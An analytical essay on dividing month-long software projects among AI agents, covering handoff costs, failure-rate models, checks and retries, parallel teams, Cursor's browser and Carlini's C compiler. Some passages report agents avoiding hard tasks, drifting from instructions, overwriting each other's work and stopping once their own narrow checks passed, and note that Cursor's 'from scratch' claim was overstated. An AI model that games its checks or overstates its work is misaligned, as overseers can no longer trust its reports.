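One of the players later said the stints were uneven. Sometimes the problem was quick to grasp and the earlier work easy to follow. At other times the player opened a ten-page list of everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had already defined a small job. For one problem about prime numbers, the job described in the notes was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often required understanding both the problem and the code.

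A simple formula describes the loss. If each stint lasts T and the newcomer spends c of it catching up, only T − c goes into new work, and the project takes

total labour = H · T / (T − c)

where H is the time one person would need without interruption. In a ten-minute relay, five minutes of reading doubles the labour, nine minutes multiplies it by ten, and with ten minutes the work never ends. Longer stints are much more forgiving. If engineers worked on the payroll program for eight hours each and spent two of them reading, they would need 28 stints and 224 hours, about a third more than one engineer working alone.

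Under Greenblatt's cap, each person could spend up to 99% of a stint catching up. On this simple model, the decomposed horizon of a task is therefore barely longer than the time a newcomer needs to learn enough to do something useful, though that can still be a long time. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. If unfamiliarity fully explains that gap, the contractors lost 80% to 94% of their time to it.

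Catching up also takes longer as a project grows. Suppose every hour of finished work adds three minutes of reading for the next person. In a relay of eight-hour stints, the reading would fill a whole stint after 160 hours of work, just short of a full work-month, and leave no time for new work. Players can avoid this by reading only what one small job requires, as with the test for prime numbers. They can also have someone spend a stint tidying the notes, as the players of at least one problem proposed in their shared document.

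The organisers did not draw strong conclusions, and one said it was unclear whether the groups had struggled because of the problems, the teams or the software. The ten-minute limit was also extreme, so the results provide little evidence about whether a month of work can be split into day-long assignments.

Microtask programming reduces how much a developer has to read. Someone divides the software project in advance into short, self-contained assignments, so a developer can contribute without knowing the rest of the program. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (LaToza, 2020) reports on a trial of the method at NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company. Each worker either implemented a very small specification, starting with a test for it, or reviewed someone else's implementation. Together they wrote about 2,800 lines of a web application. They felt that joining the project took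 less effort, and they had no trouble with the reduced face-to-face contact, but they reported problems with motivation.

The trial is better evidence than the relay that people can build working software from tiny assignments. But the application was less than a fifth the size of gotree, and someone had to write the specifications. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), which studied an earlier version of the method, found that its overhead was visible in the productivity data. The paper leaves it to future work to have the crowd make high-level decisions, such as how to structure the data. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) likewise treats larger and more complex projects as a future goal. The developers in these projects could work with little context partly because someone else had already worked out the overall design.

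### What a handoff costs

Splitting can also save money. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt expects the cost of AI work to rise at first in proportion to the length of the task, as it does for people. Near the limit of what a model can do, each further increase in task length should require more and more computing. If a coordinator kept every assignment well below this limit, the cost of the whole project would be lower and proportional to its length, apart from the added cost of the handoffs.

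*On economics of A(S)I agents*, a post from February 2026, revises an earlier estimate of these costs. The earlier version assumed an agent with a five-hour time horizon and a constant risk of failure per hour of human task time, so its chance of success on a t-hour task is 0.5^(t/5). On a 24-hour task, the chance is 3.6%, so the agent needs 28 attempts on average. Those attempts cost about $15,600 in total, compared with $3,600 for a person at $150 an hour.

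If the task is split into six four-hour jobs, the agent succeeds at each job 57% of the time and needs 1.7 attempts on average. At about $195 per job, including some supervision, the six jobs cost roughly $1,170. The agent is no more reliable than before, since its chance of getting all six right the first time is still 3.6% (0.574^6). Splitting saves money because only the failed job has to be repeated instead of all 24 hours, but this requires somebody to notice the failure immediately.

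The estimate adds $15 for each handoff, which is 10% of a person's hourly rate, or six minutes of their time. This covers specifying the next job, passing on the background and fitting the result into the whole. Five handoffs bring the total to about $1,245, roughly a third of the human cost. Yet the author concludes that four to eight pieces is usually best, and that the work would then cost one to two times as much as paying a person. The figures don't support this cost range. For six jobs to cost that much, each handoff would have to cost about $490 to $1,200, the equivalent of three to eight hours of a person's time. Either the calculation includes costs that the author did not list, or the conclusion is too pessimistic.

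A handoff probably takes more than six minutes of human time and less than eight hours, at least for well-documented software. The revised cost figures include paying a person to review every attempt for a fifth of the time the task would take a human. The best models have already reached a 40-hour horizon, which the post did not expect until November 2027. At that horizon, an agent has a 16% chance of completing a month-long, 160-hour task in one piece. Counting the failed attempts, a success costs about $47,000, while a person would charge $24,000. A ten-hour job costs about $630, so sixteen of them would cost around $10,000. The 15 handoffs could then take more than six hours of human time each before splitting the work became more expensive than hiring someone.

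However, the same post also concludes that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than having one agent retry it. The revised version assumes that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task, so every fresh agent starts again at the riskiest point. If each ten-hour job succeeds three times in four, all sixteen succeed on the first try only about 1% of the time, compared with 16% for a single agent that does everything. This matters if mistakes in the separate jobs stay hidden until the end. When someone can check each job and repeat the failures, splitting is still far cheaper. In the post's example of an 80-hour task, cutting it into eight jobs roughly halves the cost, before coordination costs.

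It is uncertain whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. The post takes the idea that it does from an analysis of METR's data, which record how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths but not when a run goes wrong. Agents may settle into a task as they work, but the data would look much the same if some tasks were beyond an agent and others well within its reach, as was partly true of GPT-5. In that case, a fresh agent would be no more likely to fail than one that had been working for hours, and splitting the project would confine the part it cannot do to one or two of the jobs.

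## Checking and repairing the pieces

An agent that works through a project in short jobs still has to get every job right. Splitting the project may not make success more likely unless someone checks the jobs along the way.

### The half-life model

The simplest model of how agents fail comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. As Zhao recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord observed in 2025 that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human task time. An agent's chance of success then halves every time a task gets longer by one time horizon, much as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

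success = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the human task time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon takes on a 168-hour project, one hour more than a work-month, the project is 4.2 half-lives long. The agent therefore succeeds 5.4% of the time.

If a coordinator cuts the project into 21 eight-hour jobs, each job is a fifth of a half-life long, and the agent has an 87% chance of succeeding at it. But the agent has to succeed at all 21, and the chance of that is (0.5^0.2)^21 = 0.5^4.2, which is 5.4% again. The exponents always add up to t/h, so neither the number nor the size of the jobs changes the result.

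METR's logistic curve predicts higher success rates on long tasks than the half-life model does, and would give this agent somewhat under a one in four chance. The half-life model is still useful because, under it, splitting a task does not by itself change the chance of success, so any improvement must come from checks and retries.

### Adding checks and retries

Now suppose someone checks each job as soon as the agent finishes it, and the agent gets up to three tries at each. If the checks are perfect, a job remains undone only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.2% of the time. The whole project then succeeds about 96% of the time. The agent makes about 24 attempts instead of 21, which is only 15% more work. Checking only at the end would help much less, since three attempts at the entire project would give just a 15% chance that at least one succeeded.

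The result depends heavily on the quality of the checks. If they miss one failure in five, each job ends up correct 97% of the time, and the project succeeds about 53% of the time. Unlimited tries would raise this only to 54%, because the agent never goes back to a faulty job that has passed its check.

Even if the project is cut into very small jobs, an agent with horizon h whose checks miss a share m of failures can do no better than an unchecked agent with a horizon of h/m. Checks that miss one failure in five can stretch a 40-hour horizon to 200 hours at most, which gives a 56% chance of completing this project. To reach 90%, the checks would have to catch about 96% of failures.

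These figures assume that the checks never reject good work and that correctly done jobs fit together, unlike the two payroll modules that rounded differently. They also assume that each try is independent of the last, so an agent that has just failed a job still has an 87% chance of getting it right on the next try. There is good evidence against this last assumption.

### Failures that repeat

Retries can correct bad luck, but they don't help with tasks the agent cannot do. For example, METR saw GPT-5 fail every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian re-analyzed METR's data to see how often repeated runs of one model on one task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, this should have happened in about 60% of the sets of runs, but it happened in 83%.

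If half of the failures in the worked example came from jobs that the agent can never do, the project would succeed at most 25% of the time, rather than 96%, even with perfect checks and unlimited tries.

Some failures are very persistent. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents returned to 185 benchmark tasks they had previously failed. They encountered each task three more times, with up to two full attempts each time. With plain retries, they solved about 23% of the tasks at the first encounter, but only 9.7% at all three. When they kept written lessons from mistakes they had repaired, they solved 18.9% at all three. In the worked example, by contrast, two more tries would fix 98% of failed jobs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the benchmark tasks were probably harder for those agents than an eight-hour job is for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

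A coordinator could also give a job that keeps failing to a different model, or divide the work differently. Either change would make the next attempt less like the last one.

### Does the risk of failure change during a run?

Ord no longer thinks that the risk is constant. Another researcher, Fergus Hamilton, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which amounts to

success = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

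The risk of failure falls as a task goes on if k is below one, and rises if k is above one. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents' failure rates systematically decline.

As in the handoff estimate, if the risk of failure falls as the agent works, splitting a project without checking the pieces lowers the chance of success. With k at 0.8, which gives a falling risk, the agent in the worked example would complete the undivided project 11% of the time and the divided one only 2%. With k at 1.2, the risk rises instead, and the agent would complete the undivided project 2% of the time and the divided one 12%. Whether the risk falls or rises matters much less when the pieces are checked. With perfect checks and three independent tries, the divided project succeeds 89% of the time when k is 0.8 and 98% when k is 1.2.

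Zhao shows that a falling risk of failure can produce the same time-horizon curve as a mix of easy and hard tasks that each have a constant risk. Such a mix can always produce a logistic curve like METR's if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is roughly what Kwa and colleagues found.

Repeated runs provide a better test. If the risk is constant, two successful runs at a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run at a two-hour task. The matching single task is longer than two hours if the risk falls during a run, and shorter if it rises. For the most capable models in METR's two data releases, Zhao's median estimates correspond to matching tasks of about 1.3 and 1.4 hours, which suggests the risk rises.

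This evidence is fragile. In the older release, the result held for all five of the most capable models, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. In the newer release, it disappeared for all ten when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. METR's data also never include the same task at two lengths, so the results might mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, rather than that agents get worse as they work. Still, Zhao found no evidence in the repeated runs of a falling risk for any model.

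Studies that follow an agent step by step also tend to find that the risk of failure rises. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk per step accelerated over a run. The increase may not affect every kind of error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models got worse at recognising whether they had seen a record before, while their handling of the current input stayed roughly stable. Failures to recognise earlier records are closer to a loss of coherence, and shorter sessions should help with them if the notes carry over what the next agent needs.

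### How earlier errors affect later ones

One reason for a rising risk could be that agents see their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect at the first turn. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test had more than a 50% chance of making at least one mistake within 15 turns.

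The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the score covered only the latest addition. Very large models handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly but still did worse when it contained errors. Qwen models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

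Removing the earlier turns from the record also reduced the problem. A fresh agent does not see its predecessor's mistakes unless they are in the notes or the work itself, and the half-life model leaves out this advantage of short sessions. Adding up numbers is far simpler than a real project, but Sinha and colleagues found the same effect in more realistic agent benchmarks.

Newer work suggests that reasoning protects models less than this experiment implied. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), 11 reasoning models did worse when their context contained a failed attempt, and their new solutions resembled that attempt, even when it was labeled incorrect. Frontier models were affected less than small ones. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five, and more than three quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake from the context. Perhaps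 reasoning helps a model ignore errors in earlier, separate steps, but not a failed attempt at the problem it is working on.

If so, an agent should sometimes retry a job without seeing its last attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared starting afresh with reflecting on the failed program, using small code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Starting afresh worked at least as well, and reflection required at least 2.5 times as much text at the two model sizes for which the paper gives a figure.

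But an agent that starts afresh may repeat the same mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), models repeated their own failed moves less often when they had an exact record of the attempt, though they still repeated many. The better choice probably depends on the model and on whether its failures come mostly from bad luck or from a strong preference for the wrong approach.

### Testing and repairing software

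Agents often recover from their errors, although the half-life model treats every error as fatal. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help, often within a few steps. For example, one agent typed its departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's form. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

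Duan and colleagues also found that recovering from an error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type and complete the task. This help may not explain the whole link between recovery and task completion, because agents probably recover more often from milder errors and on easier tasks.

In software, tests make errors much easier to notice. An agent can write tests for what the program should do, run them, fix whatever fails and run them again. Greenblatt thinks this loop is the main reason for his agents' success. The tests may be wrong too, so he suggests having several AIs write separate sets of tests, or having the agent improve the tests as the project goes on.

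Several findings support this reliance on frequent outside checks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they try to correct it without an external check, and sometimes make it worse. Long runs are also harder to check. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models that judged agents' work were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs. An agent that finds an error may also need a way to undo it. *AgentRewind* (2026) raised success on long tasks by letting agents return to an earlier saved state.

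Repairs can also introduce new faults. If each repair creates b new faults on average, clearing one fault and all the faults that follow from it takes 1/(1 − b) repairs, which is two when b is 0.5 and ten when b is 0.9. When b is one or more, the agent creates faults at least as fast as it removes them. The agent therefore has to rerun old tests after each repair, and the code has to be clean enough that a change in one place does not break several others.

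Greenblatt argues that good enough error recovery removes any limit on task length, because the agent can keep noticing and repairing its mistakes for as long as the project lasts. The h/m formula shows how this could happen, if m now stands for the share of errors that the agent never repairs. Halving that share doubles the horizon, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. As the share approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit.

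Greenblatt expects that beyond some point each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last. He thinks agents are already well past that point on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas. But the formula does not show that later doublings are easier, since the last 2% of errors may be the hardest to find. *The Horizon Gap* describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting on their own. Tests would help with such errors only if they covered the faulty part of the program.

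### Traps

An agent could repair all its ordinary mistakes and still fail because it can't do one part of a project. The reader who questioned the wide gap between Greenblatt's 50% and 90% horizons called such a part a "trap" and suggested that the chance of a trap might grow very slowly with task length, perhaps logarithmically.

Suppose that 10% of eight-hour tasks contain a trap, that 50% of 8,000-hour tasks do, and that the share rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in length. An agent that failed only the tasks with traps would have a 90% horizon of one working day and a 50% horizon of about four years. At a length of one month, about 28% of tasks would contain a trap, so the agent would complete about 72%.

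This explanation works only if traps are concentrated in certain projects, so that many long projects are routine throughout while others need ideas the agent lacks. If every eight-hour job had an independent 10% chance of containing a trap, 89% of month-long projects would have at least one. The concentration of traps fits Greenblatt's view that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, rather than a 50% chance of success on each task.

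If traps are the main obstacle, more retries will do little, but a person who supplied only the missing idea could let the agent finish the rest of the project. Someone would first have to notice that the agent was stuck on a trap rather than an ordinary bug.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used very small pieces and a different kind of check. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A person making one move per second would need 291 hours, or 1.7 work-months. In earlier tests, leading models had solved the puzzle reliably only with up to five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves.

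For each attempt at a move, the researchers made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next step.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were often signs of confusion. The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten once answers exceeded about 700 tokens. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

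If a model makes errors at a rate e, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that voting picks the right move is

1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))^k)

where k is the required lead. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and no voting, the chance of getting every move right is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

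Voting lets the system reject wrong answers without knowing the right one, but only if wrong answers rarely win the most votes. If the model consistently prefers the same wrong move, voting will select it. The errors in this experiment were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding suspect answers made these double errors less common.

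Voting also requires answers short enough to match. Two agents that write the payroll program's tax module will almost never produce identical code, so the system would need another way to decide whether their versions were equivalent. In the researchers' model, the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each answer. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly when models had to do many additions in one answer.

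The puzzle was also unusually easy to divide. Every prompt contained a complete strategy, each step was a single move, and a few lines of text could describe everything that had happened so far. Few month-long projects come with such a strategy. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could devise one. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents divide the task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps, or would take too much computing to divide.

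## Running many agents at once

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, extra model calls could be used to vote on the current move, but not to work out later moves in advance. Most software doesn't have to be written in such a strict order. Once someone has settled the payroll program's data format, several agents can write modules at the same time. Together they do at least as much work as one agent would alone, but the project finishes sooner.

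How much sooner the job finishes depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Suppose an engineer would need 10 hours to design the data format, 40 to write the longest module and 20 to fit the modules together. The 167-hour job would then take at least 70 hours, however many engineers worked on it. Agents working at ten times human speed would need at least seven hours.

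### Amdahl's law

If the parallel part of a job splits evenly, a simple formula gives the effect of adding workers. It goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 was considering computers with many processors:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here n is the number of workers and p is the share of the work that they can do in parallel.

Suppose 80% of the payroll job can run in parallel and the firm uses 20 agents, each ten times as fast as a person. The serial part is 33.4 hours of human work, which takes one agent 3.3 hours. The 20 agents share the other 133.6 hours and finish them in 40 minutes. Leaving waiting time aside, the whole job takes about 4 hours, compared with 16.7 for a single agent. Unlimited agents would still need about 3.3 hours. Going from 20 agents to 40 would save only 20 minutes, while making the original 20 twice as fast would save two hours.

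The serial part sets a minimum for the run time, but not for how long any one agent must stay coherent. Each agent spends only 40 minutes on the parallel part, and several agents could do the serial part in turn if their notes were good enough.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on teams of one to five agents. Each team got 20 small programming jobs, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, teams gained most on the largely independent sets and almost nothing on the largely serial ones, as the formula predicts. On the serial sets, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

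Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which assumes that people use extra processors to do more work in the same time. Gustafson's law may better describe how companies use large groups of agents, but the extra agents help only if the additional work is routine. In the paper's model, a person has to deal with whatever is new in a project, and adding agents doesn't make that person faster.

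### Brooks's law and the cost of coordination

The formula also leaves out the effort of working together. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that people and months are interchangeable only when the workers do not need to communicate. Newcomers have to learn the project, and their colleagues have to stop work to teach them. A team of n people also has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 10 for a team of five and 190 for a team of 20. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

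Agents read faster than people, so bringing a new one up to date takes less time, but they still interfere with each other's work. In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own jobs. The median team ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times when the researchers assigned the jobs. Agents overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the ones they depended on, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, self-organised teams spent less time waiting for their slowest member.

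Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, break the cost down for a group of jobs that could run at the same time:

parallel time = slowest job + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the time workers spend rediscovering what the coordinator already knew. Alignment is the time needed to make their results fit together, for example when two payroll modules round differently. If four modules would take an agent an hour each, running them in parallel saves time only when re-exploration and alignment add less than three hours in total. The SquidAgent system reduces both by giving every worker a copy of the coordinator's conversation and writing down shared conventions before the work begins. On nine tasks, it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average. SquidAgent estimates the length of each job in tokens rather than hours, because models predicting their own running time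 tend to give the time a human engineer would need.

Larger teams also used more tokens in total when Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. The paper treats eight as the efficient size, but this is a weak argument, since sharing one job among more agents lowers each agent's portion even if the team gains nothing. Brooks had recommended a "surgical team", in which specialists support one lead. Wu and colleagues' version matched other systems on quality and token use but took longer.

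### Cursor's browser

Cursor's week-long browser project used far larger groups of agents. Wilson Lin's January 2026 post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how the company arrived at its system of planners, workers and judges.

At first, all agents had equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent claimed a task and reported its progress. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. By Amdahl's formula, 20 agents would slow this much if 30% to 47% of the work had become serial.

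Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected a change if the file had been updated since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for solving a hard problem or making a feature work from end to end, so the project ran for long periods without progress.

Dividing the roles solved most of this. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with other workers or thinking about the project as a whole. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried a separate role for checking quality and resolving conflicts between changes, but it slowed the work, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

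The agents wrote over a million lines of code for the browser. Lin told the software developer Simon Willison that around 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). If all of them had run for the full week, that would be 336,000 agent-hours. Ten people working for six months would put in about 10,000 hours. The planners evidently divided the work well, since most changes did not conflict. Few projects could keep so many agents busy. Even if 99% of the work could be done in parallel, 2,000 agents would be only about 95 times as fast as one.

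In another experiment, Cursor's agents moved the company's own product from Solid to React, two frameworks for building web interfaces. This took more than three weeks, or over 500 hours of run time, which is about as many hours as a person works in three months. The agents added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automated checks, but Lin says it still needed careful review. Lin adds that some agents ran far too long, and that the system still needed regular fresh starts because agents drifted from their instructions or fixated on one part of the problem.

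Critics objected to Cursor's claims about the browser. When the company announced it, the project's automated build was failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison (2026) reports using them to build and open the browser on his own computer in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's. The pages he tried were legible and mostly correct, with obvious visual faults. Some of the broken builds may have resulted from Cursor's design. Lin said that requiring every change to compile would have delayed the other agents, so the system allowed a steady rate of small errors, which agents usually fixed within a few changes.

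Another objection was that the browser was not written from scratch, although Cursor's chief executive had said its rendering engine was. The Hacker News user nindalf pointed out that it relied on existing libraries to read web pages and style sheets and to run JavaScript, and dismissed it as little more than the open-source browser Servo. Lin confirmed to Willison that agents had chosen nearly all the libraries themselves, including one that handles part of the page layout. An agent had added the JavaScript library as a stopgap while others were still writing their own JavaScript engine, and JavaScript was switched off in the version Lin demonstrated.

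"From scratch" was therefore an overstatement. But a browser does more than read a page's code, and Willison took the visual faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing rendering engine. The browser is reasonable evidence that a large group of agents can keep adding to one program for a week. It is much weaker evidence that they finished a job that would take people months, because Goldman reports the browser was buggy and incomplete, and Lin never meant it to be a usable product.

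Cursor's browser project may not have needed many agents. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a critic of Cursor who directed a single agent for three days and produced a browser in 20,000 lines of code. It displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries, though it used the operating system's tools for text and images. This browser presumably did less than Cursor's, and a person was guiding the agent. Still, Cursor's version had grown to some 1.6 million lines, so neither the amount of code nor the number of agents is a good measure of how much work the job required.

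### Carlini's C compiler

Anthropic's best-known experiment with parallel agents had no planners. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked without internet access for two weeks, in February 2026 or shortly before. The experiment cost just under $20,000.

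Each agent worked in a loop of sessions. In each session, it started in a fresh environment, claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared project, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and removed the file. Sixteen agents working day and night for two weeks would put in 5,376 hours, so the nearly 2,000 sessions lasted less than three hours on average.

The compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, as well as several large programs such as the database SQLite, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it could not produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it used GCC, an established compiler, instead. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produces run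 less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

Agents with equal status, coordinating through locks, had failed at Cursor, but the same approach worked here for most of the project. One likely reason is that the test suites supplied hundreds of separate, well-defined tasks. While many tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one without a planner.

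This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini split the task by having GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and the new compiler do the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down further. This let different agents work on different files. A few faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding these took an additional search.

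In terms of Amdahl's law, Carlini turned an almost entirely serial task into a mostly parallel one. How much of a project can run in parallel therefore depends partly on whether someone finds a good way to divide it. Here Carlini found the division himself, and he put most of his effort into tests and tools that gave the agents feedback on their work. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies "without human intervention" with "almost".

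People disagree about how much human work the compiler represents. Greenblatt, who ran the two large software projects at Redwood Research, estimated roughly a year for one person. One reader thought this was too high, arguing that the agents had built only the easier parts of a compiler and had copied or translated some of the harder code. The reader still accepted that the compiler had replaced more than a month of work. Greenblatt replied that a full replacement for GCC would represent more than ten times as much work, but that nobody had claimed the agents had built one.

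Even the low estimate makes this a month-long task. At $150 an hour, an engineer costs about $25,000 for a month and $300,000 for a year, so the agents were slightly cheaper than a person by the low estimate and 15 times cheaper by the high one. But if they ran day and night, they together used between 2.7 and 32 hours for every hour a person would have needed, whereas the single agent that rebuilt gotree was much faster than a person. Each agent wrote only about seven tokens per second over the two weeks, which suggests that it spent much of its time waiting for tests.

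### Teams and single agents compared

Neither Cursor nor Carlini ran a single agent on the same project with the same budget, so their results don't show how much using a team helped. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure and giving teams and single agents the same total compute.

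On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents, because different agents could look into company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. A team unnecessarily assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, and used up its budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks, teams scored about the same as single agents on average (−0.3%).

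A fixed budget puts teams at a disadvantage because each member gets fewer steps, but it is still the right way to test whether dividing the work helps in itself. Teams also did slightly worse than single agents at fixing software bugs, where most single agents already did fairly well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also compared the two at equal budgets and found that single agents did at least as well as teams on questions that require combining several facts. This may be partly because agents lose information when they condense what they know into messages.

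These tasks are much shorter than a month. Two newer studies are closer to long projects because they use ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild whole programs, much as in MirrorCode. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The teams also took longer in most configurations because they did much more work overall.

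The most efficient teams used the extra agents only for planning. Several agents explored how the original program behaved, and then the lead wrote and checked the code alone. These teams scored as well as teams that divided every stage among agents, and they cost half as much. Having more than four agents write code helped little more, because they spread the program over more files that the lead then had to fit together. Dividing the coding was more useful on a different benchmark, which supplied the program's structure in advance.

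In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let the main agent decide what to delegate. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised scores by about one to five percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, and a single agent did at least as well as a team at equal spending. With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents shortened runs from 27 minutes to 19 when the task was to build Python libraries from written descriptions, but they did not shorten ProgramBench runs. A ProgramBench program passes no tests until one file connects its modules, and teams wrote that file later than single agents did.

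Helpers made more difference on ProgramBench's hardest tasks, but much of this advantage had little to do with working in parallel. Single agents were stopping as soon as their own narrow checks passed. A one-sentence instruction to explore the original program thoroughly first raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 for a team. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked for longer before stopping, and a team gained it only 2.8 points. (Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks instead, perhaps because their single agents reasoned less and stopped after only about 20 actions.)

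Lyu and colleagues also had some agents work on three hard programs for 8 to 12 hours, then either let a single agent continue its session or gave the same code to a fresh agent, which they restarted every three hours. The fresh agents improved the program faster during the first hour in all six comparisons, though the final scores were usually close. In the clearest case, the continuing agent spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes, and six hours later its program still passed exactly the same tests. Restarting a single agent therefore gives it one advantage of helpers, an empty context, at a lower cost.

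### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also fail even when every member does its job well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

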